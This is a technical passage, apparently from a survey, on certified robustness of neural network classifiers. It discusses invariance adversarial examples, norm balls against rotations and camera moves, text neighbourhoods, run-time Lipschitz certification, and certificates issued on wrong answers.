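Jacobsen and colleagues give the simple example of a classifier that first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1. Most MNIST pixels are already close to black or white, so rounding loses little information. A black pixel raised to 0.4 rounds back to 0, and a white pixel lowered to 0.6 rounds back to 1, so on a purely black and white image, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel can affect the classifier's answer. But a person can see a stroke drawn at 40% brightness on a black background, and may read a 4 where there used to be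 a 1.

Tramèr and colleagues explain the general mechanism with a small mathematical model they call the overly-robust features model. In this model, each input has a hidden class z, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

- Feature x₁ equals z/2, and its sign is the true label.
- Feature x₂ is +1 or −1. It equals z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2.

Across all the inputs that people could label, k is large. With k = 100, x₂ matches the class 50.5% of the time, so it is almost useless for predicting the class. But dataset builders tend to leave out unusual inputs, and the model represents this by lowering k to 1 + α for a small α. With α = 0.02, x₂ matches the class 99% of the time in the dataset.

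A classifier that uses only the sign of x₂ is right on about 99% of test inputs, because the test set went through the same selection. Since x₂ is always +1 or −1, no change of up to 0.99 can reverse its sign, so the certified accuracy at L∞ radius 0.99 is also about 99%. But a change of just over 0.5 to x₁ reverses the true label, so every certified ball contains inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

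The dataset also has many features that are each weakly related to the class, and a little random error in the labels. The most accurate classifier relies partly on these weak features, so a tiny change to all of them at once can alter its prediction. Training for accuracy alone therefore leads to sensitivity adversarial examples, while training for robustness at too large a radius leads to invariance adversarial examples.

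In MNIST, the number of pixels brighter than one half may correspond to x₂. It predicts an 8 fairly well within MNIST and is robust to changes of 0.4, but it is presumably a poor predictor of whether an arbitrary drawing shows an 8.

The model also suggests that if engineers know a feature should not matter, they can vary it at random during training to stop the network from relying on it. Tramèr and colleagues tried this on MNIST by rotating and shifting the images before attacking them. The resulting networks agreed with people more often than before, but those trained at large radii still did worse than an undefended network. Three years later, *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reported that no existing method improved resistance to invariance adversarial examples while preserving resistance to the other kind.

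### The reply that classes lie far apart

Radii of 0.3 and 0.4 are very large. Researchers use much smaller radii on other datasets, and these may be too small for a ball around an image in one class to reach another class. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues measured the L∞ distance from each training image and each test image to the nearest training image with a different label. Their datasets included SVHN, which consists of photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which consists of photographs from part of the ImageNet collection.

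| Dataset | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training | Usual radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

These figures exclude three of the 73,257 SVHN training images, which were either very noisy or duplicates with different labels. They also exclude three pairs of duplicates and two noisy images from Restricted ImageNet.

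Every distance between images of different classes is at least three times the usual radius, so the balls around them do not overlap. Yang and colleagues prove that a robust and accurate classifier then exists. Suppose any two inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart, and let the classifier choose the class with the nearest member. An input moved by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so the classifier still gives it the original label.

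A ball can contain more than one true class even when the dataset is separated, as in MNIST. A radius of 0.3 satisfies the theorem's condition, because twice 0.3 is less than the measured separation of 0.737. At that radius, people saw a different digit in 21% of the images altered automatically and 26% of those altered by hand. These altered images are not in the dataset, so they don't affect the measured separation.

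*Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) makes the same objection, that separation only rules out dataset images of another class within the radius. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem needs every input that could occur to be separated, whereas they measured finite samples. They add that some dogs may well look like cats, but standard datasets contain few such pictures.

The reply may still be right about small radii. Tramèr and colleagues tested no altered digits at 0.1, the MNIST radius in the table.

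### Photographs

Tramèr and colleagues also edited two ImageNet photographs, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple in one (an L2 distance of 19) and a hermit crab with a strawberry in the other (22). Random noise of the same size is almost invisible. A network whose prediction stays the same under every change of that size therefore misclassifies the pineapple, while one certified only at a smaller radius may misclassify images with harmless noise. The same problem arises in any dataset with small objects, since covering a small object takes only a small L2 change.

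Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested how much a photograph must change before people label it differently. Their images came from Restricted ImageNet and had 150,528 colour values each. The typical L2 distance between two images was about 130, and they estimated that random noise of size 30 does not affect what people see. They then used an adversarially trained network to compute changes of the same size. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine classes.

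About 90% of the answers no longer matched the original class. When the researchers targeted a particular new class, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Moving the image a distance of 30 directly towards a real photograph of the new class had no such effect. The nearest image that people labelled differently was therefore much closer than the nearest photograph of another class, and it lay in a different direction. This is strong evidence against using the distance between dataset images to infer that a neighbourhood has only one true label.

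This result is weaker evidence against certificates in current use, because an L2 change of 30 is ten times the radius at which Gaziv and colleagues trained the network. It alters each colour value by a root-mean-square average of about 20 steps out of 255. The short viewing time seems to matter less, because times from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds gave similar results. Changes of the same size computed with an ordinary network barely affected people, which may be why researchers had long assumed that human vision was stable at this distance.

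For CIFAR-10, whether a neighbourhood contains more than one true class depends on its radius. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) treat changes of up to 8/255 as imperceptible. They found that at 16/255 some attacked images look partly like another class, such as a frog that resembles a deer, and that at 32/255 an attack often changes the class people see. They based these findings on example images and did not survey human judges.

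Training a network to ignore such changes lowers its accuracy on unaltered images, which fell from 81.12% to 64.93% when Addepalli and colleagues raised the radius of standard adversarial training from 8/255 to 16/255. They attribute such losses to the conflict between the required label and the visible one. Their own method trains on two kinds of attack at the larger distances. It requires the original prediction for images that still resemble the original, but for images that may show a new class it allows a blend of the network's predictions on the original and on a strongly altered version. This improved robustness at both radii, but the method relies on the network's own predictions instead of human judgement, so it cannot correct a network that is wrong about where the label changes.

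Even at 8/255, the standard radius, an attack can change an image so much that raters no longer give it its original label. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a network that classified 73.71% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under AutoAttack at this radius. They showed the other 2,629 attacked images to three members of their team and to GPT-4. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 were invalid.

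In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the human raters agreed on the same wrong class. The rest showed no clear object. So for nearly 3% of the 10,000 test images, an attack at the standard radius produced what looked to most raters like a different class. The exact share is uncertain because the raters were few and belonged to the team. The true share of balls with more than one label could well be higher, since the attack targeted errors by the network and could have missed label changes that did not change the network's answer.

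Fort (2025) describes two similar cases from CIFAR-100 in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. Changes within 8/255 led a network to classify a house as a road and a sea as a mountain. A lecture audience, choosing from a short list of classes, mostly gave the same answers as the network. Two images and an informal poll are weak evidence alone, but they are consistent with the larger count.

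In both studies the network changed its answer along with the human viewers, yet a standard benchmark counts that as a failure of robustness.

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, estimate that mixed balls limit the certified accuracy of any classifier on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 to 67.49%. The best method they cite had reached 62.84%. They fitted a probability distribution to the images of each class, spread it out over the ball and calculated how much the classes then overlapped. Against the argument from separation, they point out that human annotators disagreed about the labels of more than a third of CIFAR-10 images, so some images have no single agreed label even before anyone alters them.

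The estimated limit is probably too low. Bartoldson and colleagues' network withstood attacks on 73.71% of test images at 8/255, and the true limit at 2/255 must be at least as high as the one at 8/255, because each smaller ball lies inside the larger one. The attacks may have missed some failures, but it is more likely that a distribution fitted to images with 3,072 values each exaggerates the overlap between classes.

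Bartoldson and colleagues estimate a much higher ceiling. Assuming people can correctly classify all the attacked images that the network got right, human accuracy on the full set is about 90%. Their extrapolation from many training runs also levels off near 90%, even with unlimited computing power. Certified accuracy at 8/255 is only about 35%, so the label changes found so far explain little of the shortfall.

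## The size and shape of the neighbourhood

Most benchmarks use the same ball, with one norm and one radius, for every input in the test set. That ball can be too large for an image whose true label changes under a small perturbation, and far too small for another image. It also has the wrong shape for many harmless changes, such as a slight turn of the camera. Verifiers can handle other regions, but each region needs a new assumption about what it contains.

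### What each norm covers

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. At a corner of the L∞ ball of radius 8/255 around it, every value has changed by 8/255, so the L2 distance from the image is √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. An L2 certificate at radius 0.5, a common choice for this dataset, does not cover that corner. It covers changes of 8/255 to at most 254 of the values.

Each certificate does imply a weaker one in the other norm:

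| Certificate | Largest radius it implies in the other norm |
|---|---|
| L∞, 8/255 | L2, 0.031 |
| L2, 0.5 | L∞, about 2.3/255 |

Beyond that, the two balls overlap little. A random point in the L∞ ball is at an L2 distance of about 1.0 from the centre, so almost all of that ball is outside the L2 ball. About four in five random points in the L2 ball have at least one value that differs from the centre by more than eight steps, so they are outside the L∞ ball. The mismatch grows with the size of the image. For a photograph with 150,528 values, a corner of the L∞ ball with the same radius is at an L2 distance of 12.2 from the centre.

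### Small changes that move many pixels

Both balls leave out changes that people barely notice. Raising every value in a photograph by 0.1 makes it slightly brighter, but the L∞ distance is about 25/255, three times the radius above, and the L2 distance is 5.5.

Even a small shift can produce a large Lp distance. If a white stroke 20 pixels tall and 2 wide moves one pixel to the right on a black background, 20 pixels turn from white to black and 20 from black to white. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the L2 distance is √40, about 6.3, and the L∞ distance is 1. An L∞ ball of radius 1 contains every possible image, so no useful L∞ certificate can cover this shift.

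*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) showed that rotations and shifts are enough to fool highly accurate classifiers. It also found that the usual way of computing an attack, following the direction in which the error rises fastest, does not reliably find the worst rotation or shift. An attacker can instead try many combinations of angle, horizontal shift and vertical shift, since these are the only three numbers to choose.

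Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, did this with a grid of 300 combinations of angle and shift. They compared networks that had trained on different kinds of altered image:

| Test set | Training | Accuracy under L∞ attack | Accuracy under rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 2.18% | 0.19% |
| MNIST | L∞ attacks | 95.88% | 0.57% |
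| MNIST | Rotations and shifts | 0.18% | 96.63% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0.00% | 25.94% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ attacks | 54.13% | 15.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotations and shifts | 0.00% | 82.31% |

Robustness to L∞ changes gave almost no protection against rotations and shifts, and vice versa. On CIFAR-10, L∞ training made networks more vulnerable to rotations and shifts. These results come from attacks, but a certificate for the L∞ ball would not have covered rotations and shifts either. Training on both kinds of change and on combinations of them helped. The best such network on CIFAR-10 classified 40.24% of images correctly when the attacker rotated and shifted each image and then added an L∞ attack.

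Larger models have the same weakness. *Lost in Translation* (2024) reports that DINOv2, a large vision model, was less than 63% robust when an attacker could pick the worst one-pixel shift for each image.

### Certifying a range of angles

A rotation has one parameter, the angle, and a shift has two. The rotated versions of an image therefore form a curve through the space of all images, however many pixels the image has. To certify robustness to rotation, a verifier has to prove that the network assigns the same class to every point on that curve.

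Certifying a network against rotation first requires a formula for each pixel of the rotated image. The program traces the pixel back to its position in the original. This position usually falls between pixels, so the new value is a weighted average of the four nearest ones. The simplest way to enclose all the rotated images is to take the lowest and highest value that each pixel reaches over the range of angles. This gives a box, which an ordinary verifier can handle.

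A box that bounds each pixel separately over a range of rotations contains far more than the rotated images, because it also includes combinations of pixel values from different angles. The same happens when a bright dot shifts from one pixel to the next. After a fraction t of the move, the first pixel has brightness 1 − t and the second has brightness t. Each ranges from 0 to 1, so the box also contains an image with no dot and an image with two. If the network changes its class on either of these, the verifier cannot certify the shift, even though no shift produces such an image.

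Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, bound each pixel with straight lines that are functions of the angle, which preserves the link between the pixels. In the dot example, the lines 1 − t and t describe the two pixels exactly, so they exclude the false images. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certified geometric robustness* that the box is the special case in which every line is horizontal.

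For a rotated image the lines take more work. Balunović and colleagues give an example of one pixel whose image turns by up to 45 degrees, or 0.785 radians:

1. The program samples five angles φ between 0.1 and 0.7 radians. The pixel's value falls from 0.98 to 0.44. The best line that stays below all five samples is 1.07 − 0.90φ.
2. This line might still lie above the true curve between the samples. The program calculates a limit on how fast the pixel can change with the angle, and uses it to prove that the line is never too high by more than 0.10.
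3. It lowers the line by that amount, to 0.97 − 0.90φ, which is a valid lower bound at every angle in the range.

An upper line comes from the same procedure. The effect on certification is large. These figures are shares of the images that the network classified correctly to begin with, out of 100 per test:

| Test set | Change, in either direction | Attack succeeded | Certified with boxes | Certified with lines |
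|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Rotation up to 30° | 0.0% | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| MNIST | Shift up to 2 pixels | 1.0% | 0.0% | 77.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Scaling up to 20% | 11.2% | 19.1% | 70.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation up to 10° | 10.8% | 28.4% | 87.8% |

The boxes here came from interval arithmetic on each step of the rotation formula, so they were somewhat larger than the tightest possible boxes.

A verifier can also cut the range of angles into slices and certify each slice separately. Cohen and colleagues rewrote the method for graphics processors, which made it fast enough to be practical with many thin slices. With slices of 6 degrees, they certified 86% of 100 MNIST images for rotations up to 30 degrees. With slices of 1 degree, they certified 98%, which was every image that the network classified correctly. The time per image fell from 211 seconds for the original program to 0.4 seconds.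 On CIFAR-10 they certified 65% of images for rotations up to 10 degrees, and on TinyImageNet 18% for rotations up to 5 degrees.

*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) tightens the bounds in another way, by using several joined line segments for each pixel instead of straight lines. With 6-degree slices, this certified 91% of the same MNIST images, five percentage points more than straight lines did, but it took 28 seconds per image compared with about one second.

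Thin slices do not always make box bounds tight enough to certify an image. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) present a very fast interval-based verifier that did not get past 23% on Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, even with ten million slices per image. Its speed makes it useful in training, however, and when Yang and colleagues trained a network with these bounds, it certified 63.2% of CIFAR-10 images for rotations up to 10 degrees.

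### Moving the camera

Rotating a stored image only approximates rotating a camera. Rotating a camera brings new scenery into the frame, while software that rotates an image has to make up the missing pixels. Moving a camera also changes the perspective, so near objects shift relative to far ones.

*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) handles perspective for flat scenes such as road markings, traffic signs and runways. If nothing blocks the view, an exact formula gives the new image from the camera's position and direction, and the method of bounding lines works as before. A norm ball large enough to contain these images would also contain so many others that a verifier could prove nothing useful about it.

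For a network that tells pilots whether a runway is visible, the method certified 16% of test images when the camera could move by 10 centimetres, and 1% when it could turn by 1 degree. The network had not been trained for robustness, so better figures may be possible. Moving the camera also leaves gaps in the image, and the results depend on how these are filled. On CIFAR-10, with sideways turns of up to 2.5 degrees, the method certified 34% of images when the gaps were filled with black and 42% when they were filled by repeating pixels from the edge. A certificate of this kind assumes that the scene is flat and that the gaps are filled realistically.

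MetaRoom, a benchmark in the 2026 verification contest, does not assume a flat scene. Its images show objects in indoor rooms, and a dense three-dimensional scan of each room supplies the view from any camera position. For each test, its makers recorded the lowest and highest value of every pixel over a small camera move and gave the verifier the resulting box. Ladner and colleagues report that the best verifiers proved 93 of the 100 properties and found counterexamples to six.

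The moves, however, are only about a hundredth of a millimetre, or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. *M-WAM* (2026) reports that raising a robot's camera by 5 centimetres cut the success rates of the competing control networks by 39 to 57 percentage points, and that of the paper's own network by fewer than seven. One MetaRoom box spans two hundredths of a millimetre, so covering that rise would take 2,500 boxes end to end. A camera can shift in three directions and turn in three more, and covering 2,500 steps in all six would take about 2 × 10²⁰ boxes.

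The six counterexamples also need careful interpretation. Each is a point in a box at which the network's predicted class changes. But the box allows each pixel to take its value from a different camera position, so the point may be an image that no camera in the room could take.

### Neighbourhoods from example images and generators

No simple formula describes fog, dust on a lens or motion blur. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) lets the engineer supply altered versions of an image and defines the neighbourhood as all weighted averages of them. An average of a clear photograph and a foggy one looks roughly like lighter fog, and the only variables in the verification are the weights, one per image. The method does not cover changes of viewpoint, because averaging two views produces a double exposure rather than an intermediate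 view.

A generator, a neural network that produces images, can describe more complicated changes. In the contest's distribution-shift benchmark, the generator takes an MNIST digit and a short code and returns a slanted version of the digit, which a classifier then labels. The verifier treats the two networks as one, holds the digit fixed and lets the code vary within a small ball. Ladner and colleagues report that the best verifiers settled all 72 cases, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples.

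These proofs cover only the images that the generator can produce. They apply to slanted digits in general only if the generator has learned the ways people actually slant them. The generator could also turn one digit into another, and a network that satisfied the certificate would then give the wrong answer. For slanting, an engineer could check the generator against the exact formula, or certify the formula directly, as Cohen and colleagues do, but no such check exists for fog.

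Another benchmark in the contest pairs a generator that draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance with a second network that estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier has to prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. Here the correct distance is known at every point of the neighbourhood, provided the generator draws the vehicle where requested. The best verifiers proved 8 of the 21 properties and found counterexamples to 12. A counterexample might mean that the second network misjudged the distance, or that the generator drew the vehicle in the wrong place.

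### Neighbourhoods of text

Text is discrete, so a neighbourhood of a sentence can be a finite list, which a program can in principle certify by running the classifier on every entry. For example, one typing error (one character changed, added or removed) can turn a text of 100 characters, made up of 26 letters and the space, into about 5,300 other texts. A small classifier can process that many quickly. Allowing two errors raises the number to about 14 million.

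The number of possible inputs grows even faster with word substitutions. If ten words in a sentence have five synonyms each, there are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, versions of the sentence. A verifier can avoid checking each version by working with word vectors, the lists of numbers through which words enter a network. It draws a box around the vectors of each word and its synonyms, then carries all the boxes through the network together. As with rotations, the boxes also contain points that correspond to no real input. The certificate also depends on the synonym list, and whether one word can replace another depends on context. For example, "spicy" can replace "hot" in a restaurant review but not in a weather report.

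Researchers have built certificates for substitutions, for deleted words and for edits that a user defines with a small program. The makers of safeNLP, the contest's benchmark for sentences, say that researchers never settled on a common test for this work. Their benchmark uses two sets of sentences, one in which people ask a chatbot whether it is human and another in which they ask for medical advice. European law requires the chatbot to answer the first question truthfully. For each sentence that the classifier should recognise, a program made variants with altered characters or words, and a language model wrote paraphrases. Another language model, Sentence-BERT, turned each variant into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The neighbourhood is the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains these embeddings.

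The best verifiers settled all 1,080 cases. They proved 418 and found counterexamples to 662, so the class changes somewhere in 61% of the boxes. A point in a box need not be the embedding of any sentence, so this does not mean that a paraphrase changed the class in 61% of cases.

The proofs assume that a sentence is in the box if and only if it has the same meaning as the original, but a sentence with a different meaning, perhaps because of an added "not", could fall inside, and a new paraphrase could fall outside. Suppose the program makes 20 variants at random and the 30 numbers vary independently. A further variant then has a 19/21 chance of falling within the range of the earlier ones in any one dimension, and a (19/21)³⁰ chance, about 5%, of doing so in all 30. With 100 variants, the chance for all 30 is 55%. The numbers in real embeddings are not independent, but a box around a modest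 number of examples is still likely to miss many others.

These certificates also cover very little of the system. The proof applies to the classifier, which has 128 hidden units and about 4,000 parameters, but not to Sentence-BERT, which does most of the interpretation of the sentence.

### A radius for each class or each input

A less drastic fix is to keep the ball but vary its radius from one input to the next. With a single radius, engineers must either shrink the ball for every image or accept certificates that require wrong answers for the few images whose balls contain a second class. With a radius for each image, they can shrink only those few balls. Setting a radius for each class is a compromise that takes less work, since a task with ten classes needs only ten judgements.

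In deterministic certification, the network stays the same when the radius changes, so a certificate at radius 0.1 around one image remains valid whatever radius the verifier uses for the next. (Randomised smoothing is different because the noise is part of the classifier.) A verifier can also search for the largest radius it can certify at each input, halving the remaining range with every run. Ten runs locate that radius to within a thousandth of the starting range, if none of them times out.

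That largest radius describes the network and should not serve as the target. A network that gives every input the same label passes at any radius. The target has to come from the task, and it is limited by the distance between inputs. If a network has certificates for class A within r₁ of one input and class B within r₂ of another, the two balls cannot share a point, because the network would have to give that point two classes. The sum r₁ + r₂ therefore cannot exceed the distance between the inputs. Chowdhury and Urner's rule, which uses at most half the distance to the nearest example with a different label, stays within this limit. An engineer could also split the distance unevenly, with a larger share for a class whose members tolerate larger changes.

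When the network is in use, the true label of an input is unknown, so the engineer can use the predicted class instead, either looking up the radius for that class or measuring the distance to the nearest training example of any other class. If the prediction is right, this gives the intended radius. If it is wrong, the radius may be wrong too, but a certificate for a wrong prediction is useless whatever its radius. Even when the prediction is right, half the distance to the nearest example of another class can be too large a radius, because the true label may change sooner.

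Goodfellow and Papernot expected the region that shares a label to have an irregular shape, which no choice of radius can produce. Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, fit the shape to the data without using labels. For each input, they find the 500 nearest training examples and apply randomised smoothing with more noise in the directions where these examples vary more. The certified region is an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that is longest in those directions.

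On 100 photographs of faces, where the task was to tell whether the person was smiling, they reached a certified accuracy of 92% at noise level 0.5, compared with 45% for ordinary smoothing. These figures are not directly comparable, because in ordinary smoothing the noise level applies directly to every pixel value, while here it multiplies the variation among the neighbours. The same level therefore means different amounts of noise and different regions.

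The ellipsoid is also small. It has no thickness outside the 500 directions, so it does not cover ordinary pixel noise. With the 100 noisy copies per image that Niazi and colleagues used, it can extend at most 1.5 standard deviations of the neighbours' variation along any axis, even at noise level 1. Each of the 500 neighbours lies about 22 of these units from their average, so for an image near that average, the certificate covers less than a tenth of the way to any neighbour. Extending it further could bring back the problem of mixed labels, because a smiling face's nearest neighbours may include faces that are not smiling.

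## Certified test points and the inputs met in use

Engineers certify a network on a set of test images and then use it on new ones. A certificate at one test image covers only the inputs within ε of that image. Certified accuracy on the test set estimates certified accuracy on new images from the same source. Neither gives a guarantee for images from other sources, although readers may infer one from a phrase such as "certified robust network".

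### What certified accuracy estimates

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with a certified accuracy of 58.4% at an L2 radius of 36/255, on all 10,000 test images. If those images are independent random draws from some distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the certified accuracy on that distribution is

0.584 ± 1.96 × √(0.584 × 0.416 / 10,000) = 0.584 ± 0.010

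or 57.4% to 59.4%. So for a new image from the same source, there is a chance of about 58% that the network classifies it correctly and that a verifier can prove the class constant throughout the ball. If an attacker then changes each image by at most 36/255, without altering its true label, the network should still be right at least 57% of the time.

Smaller test sets give much wider confidence intervals. De Palma's 64.4% on 500 images has an interval of about 60% to 69%. A result of 65% on 100 images, typical of the rotation experiments, has an interval of about 56% to 74%.

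The interval also assumes that nobody used the test images to choose the network's settings, although Kaulen and colleagues found that people commonly do. It describes an average over random draws, but an attacker who can choose which image to submit will pick one from the 42% without a certificate.

If the source of the images changes, the estimate is no longer justified. Suppose a fifth of the images come from a new camera. The certified accuracy on the mixture could be anywhere from 47%, if the network fails on all the new images, to 67%, if it succeeds on all of them. The old test set cannot narrow that range. *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (2021) treats the robustness of certified networks on corrupted images as a separate question. Some definitions of robustness do not cover new inputs. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026), for example, defines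 a network's robustness as the share of a finite dataset that a complete verifier can certify.

### How few new inputs the verified balls contain

An engineer might hope to use the certificates more directly, by checking whether a new input falls inside a ball that a verifier has already certified. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, found that this does not work even for handwritten digits. They measured the L∞ distance between every pair of MNIST images with the same label. For each digit, even the closest pair was well over 0.05 apart, and 0.05 was the largest radius in the 2021 verification contest. Balls around the training images therefore cover 0% of the test images. (Images of different digits are no help, since Yang and colleagues found that they are at least 0.7 apart.)

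Under the L∞ norm, two images almost inevitably lie outside each other's balls, because a single stroke edge in a slightly different place is enough to put them there. Even if each of the 784 pixels had an independent 99% chance of matching to within 0.05, only about one pair of images in 2,600 would match at every pixel.

Enlarging the balls around training images to cover test images is difficult. Geng and colleagues show a test image of a 1, the training image nearest to it, and an altered copy of that training image which the network classifies as an 8. The altered copy is 0.2 from the training image, closer than the test image is. Any ball around the training image large enough to contain the test image would also contain the error, so no verifier could certify it. A network trained for robustness might allow a larger ball, but at a radius of 0.4 many balls already contain images that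 people see as a different digit.

Geng and colleagues propose replacing balls with regions defined by which hidden units are active. Their finding does not undermine certified accuracy as an estimate, because a sample can represent a population even if no other member of the population is close to a sampled one. But it means the individual certificates are almost useless after testing.

### Certifying each input as it arrives

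A system can instead compute a new certificate for every input it receives and abstain from answering when the check fails. The check must be fast, and a complete verifier that takes up to 1,000 seconds per image is too slow for most uses.

Leino and colleagues use a Lipschitz bound. Let Kᵢ be a number such that the score of class i never changes by more than Kᵢ per unit of distance, anywhere in the input space. If the network predicts class j for an input with scores y, the system computes

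y⊥ = the largest value, over all rival classes i, of yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε

The value y⊥ is the highest score among the other classes if, within the ball, all their scores rise and class j's score falls as fast as the bounds allow. If yⱼ is greater than y⊥, no other class can score higher than class j in the ball, and the system returns j. Otherwise it abstains.

In the three-unit network from the first section, the score of class A has a steepest slope of 19, and class B has a constant score of 0. At x = 0, A scores 5. With ε = 0.1, y⊥ is 1.9, which is below 5, so the system answers A. With ε = 0.5, y⊥ is 9.5, which is above 5, so the system abstains, even though the class is constant in that ball. The bound is too cautious here because it uses the slope of 19, which occurs only above x = 0.6, outside the ball.

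Training can reduce this problem. Leino and colleagues treat "abstain" as an extra class that is never the right answer, so training penalises the network for slopes that are steeper than necessary. They also prove that if separate bounds around each input certify some finite set of inputs, then another classifier exists that gives those inputs the same classes and certifies all of them with a single global bound. The proof does not show that training will find that classifier.

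The check adds almost no computation to running the network, because the Kᵢ are fixed after training. Certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images took 0.4 seconds, while randomised smoothing took more than ten hours. The network classified 77.0% of the images correctly without the check, but only 58.4% were both correct and certified, so the system abstained on 18.6% of the images even though the network had classified them correctly.

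In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) showed that an attacker could exploit errors in earlier run-time certifiers. They also built a certifier and formally verified its code.

### Valid certificates on wrong answers

A certificate issued at run time covers the ball of radius ε around the input the network receives. If an attacker has moved the original input by at most ε, the original lies in that ball, so the network gives both inputs the same class. The certificate does not guarantee this for larger changes.

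Suppose that in the three-unit task the true class is A for every input up to 2. The network correctly assigns x = 0 to class A, but if an attacker moves the input to 1.5, the network incorrectly assigns it to class B. Since the network changes class at about 0.895, the wrong answer has a valid certificate for any radius up to 0.6. The Lipschitz check certifies the wrong answer at that radius, but certifies the correct answer at x = 0 only up to 0.26. A run-time system with ε = 0.5 would therefore abstain on the original input and return the wrong answer on the altered one.

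Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, demonstrated this on real image classifiers. They made changes that were large in the L2 and L∞ norms but hard to notice, judging by the examples they show, and the classifiers gave the altered images wrong labels with valid certificates. For randomised smoothing, the average certified radii were as follows:

| Test set | Noise level | Unaltered images | Altered images |
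|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the wrong answers on altered images had larger certified radii than the answers on ordinary images at every noise level, so a system that rejected inputs with small radii would tend to reject the ordinary images first. On ImageNet, the altered images had clearly smaller radii than the ordinary ones at the two higher noise levels, perhaps because Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong classes to save computation.

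On average, nine small networks given interval-based certified training on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ radius of 8/255 correctly classified and certified 27.9% of the unaltered images. They misclassified and certified 33.1% of the altered ones. For eight larger networks, the figures were 28.8% and 32.7%.

Ghiasi and colleagues point out that none of these certificates was false. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) reports that certificates can even help an attacker. An attack that used them reduced the median size of the change needed to cause an error by more than 10%.

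### Why no useful classifier is robust at every input

A verifier cannot avoid the choice of inputs by proving that a network is robust everywhere, because no network that uses at least two classes is robust with a fixed radius ε at every input. Suppose such a network existed, and that it assigned input a to class A and input b to class B. A finite sequence of points along the straight line from a to b, with neighbouring points at most ε apart, would connect the two inputs. Each point would lie in the ball of radius ε around the one before it, so the network would give both the same class. It would therefore assign b to class A, which is a contradiction.

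The argument works for any connected input space (one that is all in one piece), because such a space contains a chain of this kind. It also works for digital images when ε is at least 1/255. Moving every pixel value one step at a time turns any image into any other in at most 255 moves, and if the two images have different classes, the class must change during one of those moves.

Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, use a similar proof to argue that nobody can certify robustness and that efforts to do so are misguided. They start from a common definition, under which a classifier is certifiably robust if one can easily obtain, for any input, a guarantee that its prediction is constant in some set around that input. No such guarantee exists for an input at a class boundary. They write of the verification contest that "any classifier declared local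 robust is guaranteed not to be so".

A logic solver searched for counterexamples in 13 binarised networks, whose internal values are restricted so that such a solver can analyse them. Eight of the networks classified MNIST digits and five classified CIFAR-10 images. In every network the solver found two inputs that differed in a single value but had different classes, usually within a few seconds. The solver could choose any pixel values, so the inputs did not have to look like a digit or an object.

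The proof is correct, but the conclusion is too strong. A contest result covers a network's robustness at a particular image, so a failure at some other input does not make it false. Not every failure is a defect, because even a perfect classifier is not robust at inputs close to its class boundaries. The share of inputs met in use that lie close to a boundary is what matters, and certified accuracy gives a bound on that share for a given source of inputs.

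Izza and Marques-Silva anticipate the reply that only likely inputs matter. They answer that a distribution inferred from a tiny part of the input space may be wrong, and that an unlikely input can still occur. Both are good reasons to call certified accuracy an estimate instead of a guarantee. They also object that verifiers treat every input in a ball as possible and have no clear way to account for a distribution. But treating every input as possible makes a successful proof stronger, since the proof covers the likely inputs in the ball along with the rest.

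### Robust unless unsure

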